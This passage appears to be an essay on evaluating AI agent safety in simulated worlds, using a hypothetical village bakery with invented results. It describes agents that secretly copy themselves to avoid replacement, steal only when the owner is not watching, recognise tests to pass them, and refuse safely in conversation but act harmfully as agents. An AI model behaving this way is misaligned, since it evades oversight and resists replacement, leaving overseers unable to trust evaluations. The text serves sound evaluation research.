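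One likely candidate for that list is the way in which the agent acts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. The answers may not predict what an agent built on the same model would do, because four things are different:

- The questionnaire is short and points out the moral issue, while an agent receives a mass of messages and files and has to notice the issue itself.
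- The questionnaire usually offers a few answers, while an agent can combine simple commands into actions that nobody listed.
- The model usually answers once, while an agent sees the consequences of each step and adapts.
- The agent's software gives it memory and prompts it to plan, which changes how the model reasons.

In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to say whether it will. An agent in the same position would see a fire safety policy, an email about a software update and colleagues discussing lunch. It would have to work out that the update would replace it, and then find a way to copy itself.

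The evidence supports their doubts, though they call it preliminary. Models that refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out when working as agents. In one experiment they cite, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not in agentic tasks.

This criticism applies to the simplest of Cannell's simboxes, the text role-playing game, if designers reduce it to a list of options. A photorealistic bakery that ended with a multiple-choice question would also be a questionnaire. A blocky village where the agent has to bake, trade and talk would be closer to deployment, especially if the agent had the same memory and tools as the one in the real bakery.

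### Five conclusions from one village

Suppose that designers build such a village, and that the bakery's owner tells the agent never to take wheat from the neighbour's field. They could draw five kinds of conclusion from what happens next (all the results are invented):

| Conclusion | Result in the village | What has to match the real bakery |
|---|---|---|
| A failure is possible | One agent repeats the order in its notes, then takes the wheat | Very little, if the agent understood the order and could obey it |
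| Method A is better than method B | Agents trained with A steal in 2% of episodes, those trained with B in 5% | Anything that affects one method more than the other |
| A factor causes the failure | Agents steal in 3% of episodes without a deadline and 12% with one | What the factor means to the agent |
| The failure occurs at a given rate | The agent steals in 4% of episodes | How often each situation arises, and how the agent acts in it |
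| The system is safe to release | The agent never steals in a million episodes | Every situation that could lead to serious harm |

First, a low-fidelity test can refute a general claim, which is the kind of conclusion Mook defended. If a developer claims that a training method produces agents that always obey, one clear theft in the test refutes the claim, even if the simulated wheat looks unrealistic. The theft doesn't show that the agent would steal from a real shop, where it might have no reason or opportunity.

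### Comparing two methods

Designers can compare two methods without knowing the true rate of theft for either, as long as the village results rank the methods correctly. With 2,000 episodes for each method, the difference between 2 and 5 per cent is far too large to be due to chance, but it could still be misleading.

Suppose that agents trained with method A never steal while the owner is watching, but steal 20 per cent of the time when she isn't. Agents trained with method B steal 5 per cent of the time in either case. If *s* is the share of episodes in which the owner is watching, then

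theft rate for A = (1 − *s*) × 20 per cent

theft rate for B = 5 per cent.

In the village, the owner watches 90 per cent of the time, so A's rate is 2 per cent and A looks better. In the real bakery she watches half the time, so A's rate is 10 per cent and B is better. B becomes the better method when *s*, the share of time she watches, falls below 75 per cent. Running more episodes at 90 per cent would only make designers more confident in the wrong answer. They need to match *s* to the real bakery, as engineers match the Reynolds number, or compare the methods at several values of *s*.

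*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) makes a similar point about simulated societies, which researchers often judge by whether the characters sound human. Many real policies work by changing people's surroundings, such as the chance of an audit or what a website shows them. A simulation without those mechanisms can make the worse policy look better, even if every conversation in it is convincing. Similarly, the village's owner could talk exactly like a baker and still check the stockroom far too often.

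### Finding a cause

Simple worlds are good for finding causes, because designers can change one thing and leave the rest alone. They would randomly choose which episodes have a deadline, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. But designers can easily change two things by mistake. Wilson and colleagues describe an imaginary experiment on free school breakfasts in which teachers also help children with homework during the meal. In the village, the deadline might come with a story about a harvest festival, and the agent might assume that neighbours share their wheat at festivals. A third group of episodes, with the festival but no deadline, would separate the two explanations.

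Even a sound experiment shows only that the deadline causes thefts in this village. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) reports a project that randomly assigned thousands of people to different experimental designs, all testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. Results varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error, which is the uncertainty that comes from studying a limited number of people. Designers who use only one village would miss this source of uncertainty.

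*The hidden complexity of the simple world of basic experimental psychology* (2025) goes further, arguing that a mechanism isolated in a laboratory cannot explain behaviour in real life, where many mechanisms act together. But most of the laboratory effects in Mitchell's results kept their direction in the field, so laboratory findings seem to be at least some guide to it. The results also suggest that large effects deserve more trust than small ones. If the deadline raised thefts from 3 to only 3.5 per cent, its effect could easily be the opposite in a real bakery. However, Mitchell's data are about people, and AI agents may be less consistent.

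### Estimating a rate

The designers put the neighbour's wheat within reach in every episode, so the 4 per cent theft rate doesn't predict how often thefts would happen at the bakery. If a similar temptation arose there once a week, 4 per cent would mean about two thefts a year. Designers could use a real bakery's records to count how often such temptations arise, so the village doesn't have to match that frequency.

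It does have to reproduce how the agent responds to them, which is harder. List gives an example from research on generosity. In a laboratory game, making gifts 1 per cent cheaper might increase them by about 2.5 per cent, an elasticity of 2.5. A government may not be able to use this figure to predict the effect of a tax break for charity, because the participants know that researchers are observing them and the game isn't the market in which people normally give. List concludes that laboratory and field experiments measure different quantities, so both results can be right even when they disagree.

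### Deciding on release

The decision to release the agent depends on more than its rate of theft. It also depends on how much harm each failure could do, whether people could stop it in time, and what else the agent could do in the real world. A perfect record in the village doesn't establish any of these, and by the rule of three it doesn't even rule out rare thefts there.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that other companies can connect a language model to memory, tools and instructions that its developer never tested. The agent in the village is only one of many that people will build from the same model. A perfect record in the village could help justify releasing the model, but developers would also need evidence about the other agents and about situations that don't occur in the village.

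### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

A village test could still stop a release. Suppose that developers test 200 training methods, and that half of them produce agents that would seriously disobey people in the real world. The safe methods rarely fail in the village. Most of the unsafe ones pass, because their agents recognise the test or find nothing there worth disobeying for:

| | Fail in the village | Pass in the village |
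|---|---|---|
| 100 safe methods | 2 | 98 |
| 100 unsafe methods | 30 | 70 |

Of the 32 methods that fail, 30 are unsafe, so failing the test raises the probability that a method is unsafe from 50 to 94 per cent. Passing lowers it only to 42 per cent, because 70 of the 168 methods that pass are unsafe.

The difference arises because the village fails to catch most of the unsafe methods. If it caught 99 of the 100, only one of the 99 methods that passed would be unsafe, and a pass would be excellent evidence of safety. Developers can't assume that their village catches that many, particularly if the agent's worst options would involve computers and the village has none.

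A failure is also strong evidence only if safe methods rarely fail. If 25 of the safe methods failed too, 30 of the 55 methods that failed would be unsafe, and a failure would raise the probability that a method is unsafe only from 50 to 55 per cent. This could happen if safe agents often treated the village as a game or couldn't do what the villagers asked.

### When a failure misleads

People who burn down villages in Minecraft usually wouldn't burn down real ones. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) argues that whether a laboratory result generalises depends on what the participants take the situation to mean, rather than on whether it looks like everyday life. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues mention a similar problem in flight simulators, a "simulator mind set" in which pilots become too relaxed or do things that would be unacceptable in a real aircraft.

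To check whether this explains the thefts, designers could have a real person play the neighbour and tell the agent so in half the episodes, chosen at random. If the thefts stop in those episodes, the agent probably saw the neighbour as just part of the game in the others. If they continue, as Mythos 5's attacks did when researchers added evidence that its target was real, the game is a poor explanation for the thefts.

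Lack of skill calls for a different check. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish a capability, which is what a model can do if it tries, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. A test of obedience is meant to measure a propensity, but an agent that can't obey will fail it too. Suppose that the owner tells the agent not to trample the beetroot, and it does so in 30 per cent of episodes. In separate control episodes, designers give it no other job and reward it only for crossing the garden without stepping on a plant:

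| Trampling in normal episodes | Trampling in control episodes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | The agent can't steer well enough |
| 30% | 1% | The agent can avoid the beetroot but often doesn't |

In the first case, designers should widen the paths or improve the controls before they test obedience again. The second case is better evidence of disobedience, although the agent may have forgotten the order while doing other work. Asking it to repeat the order at the end of each episode would help rule that out.
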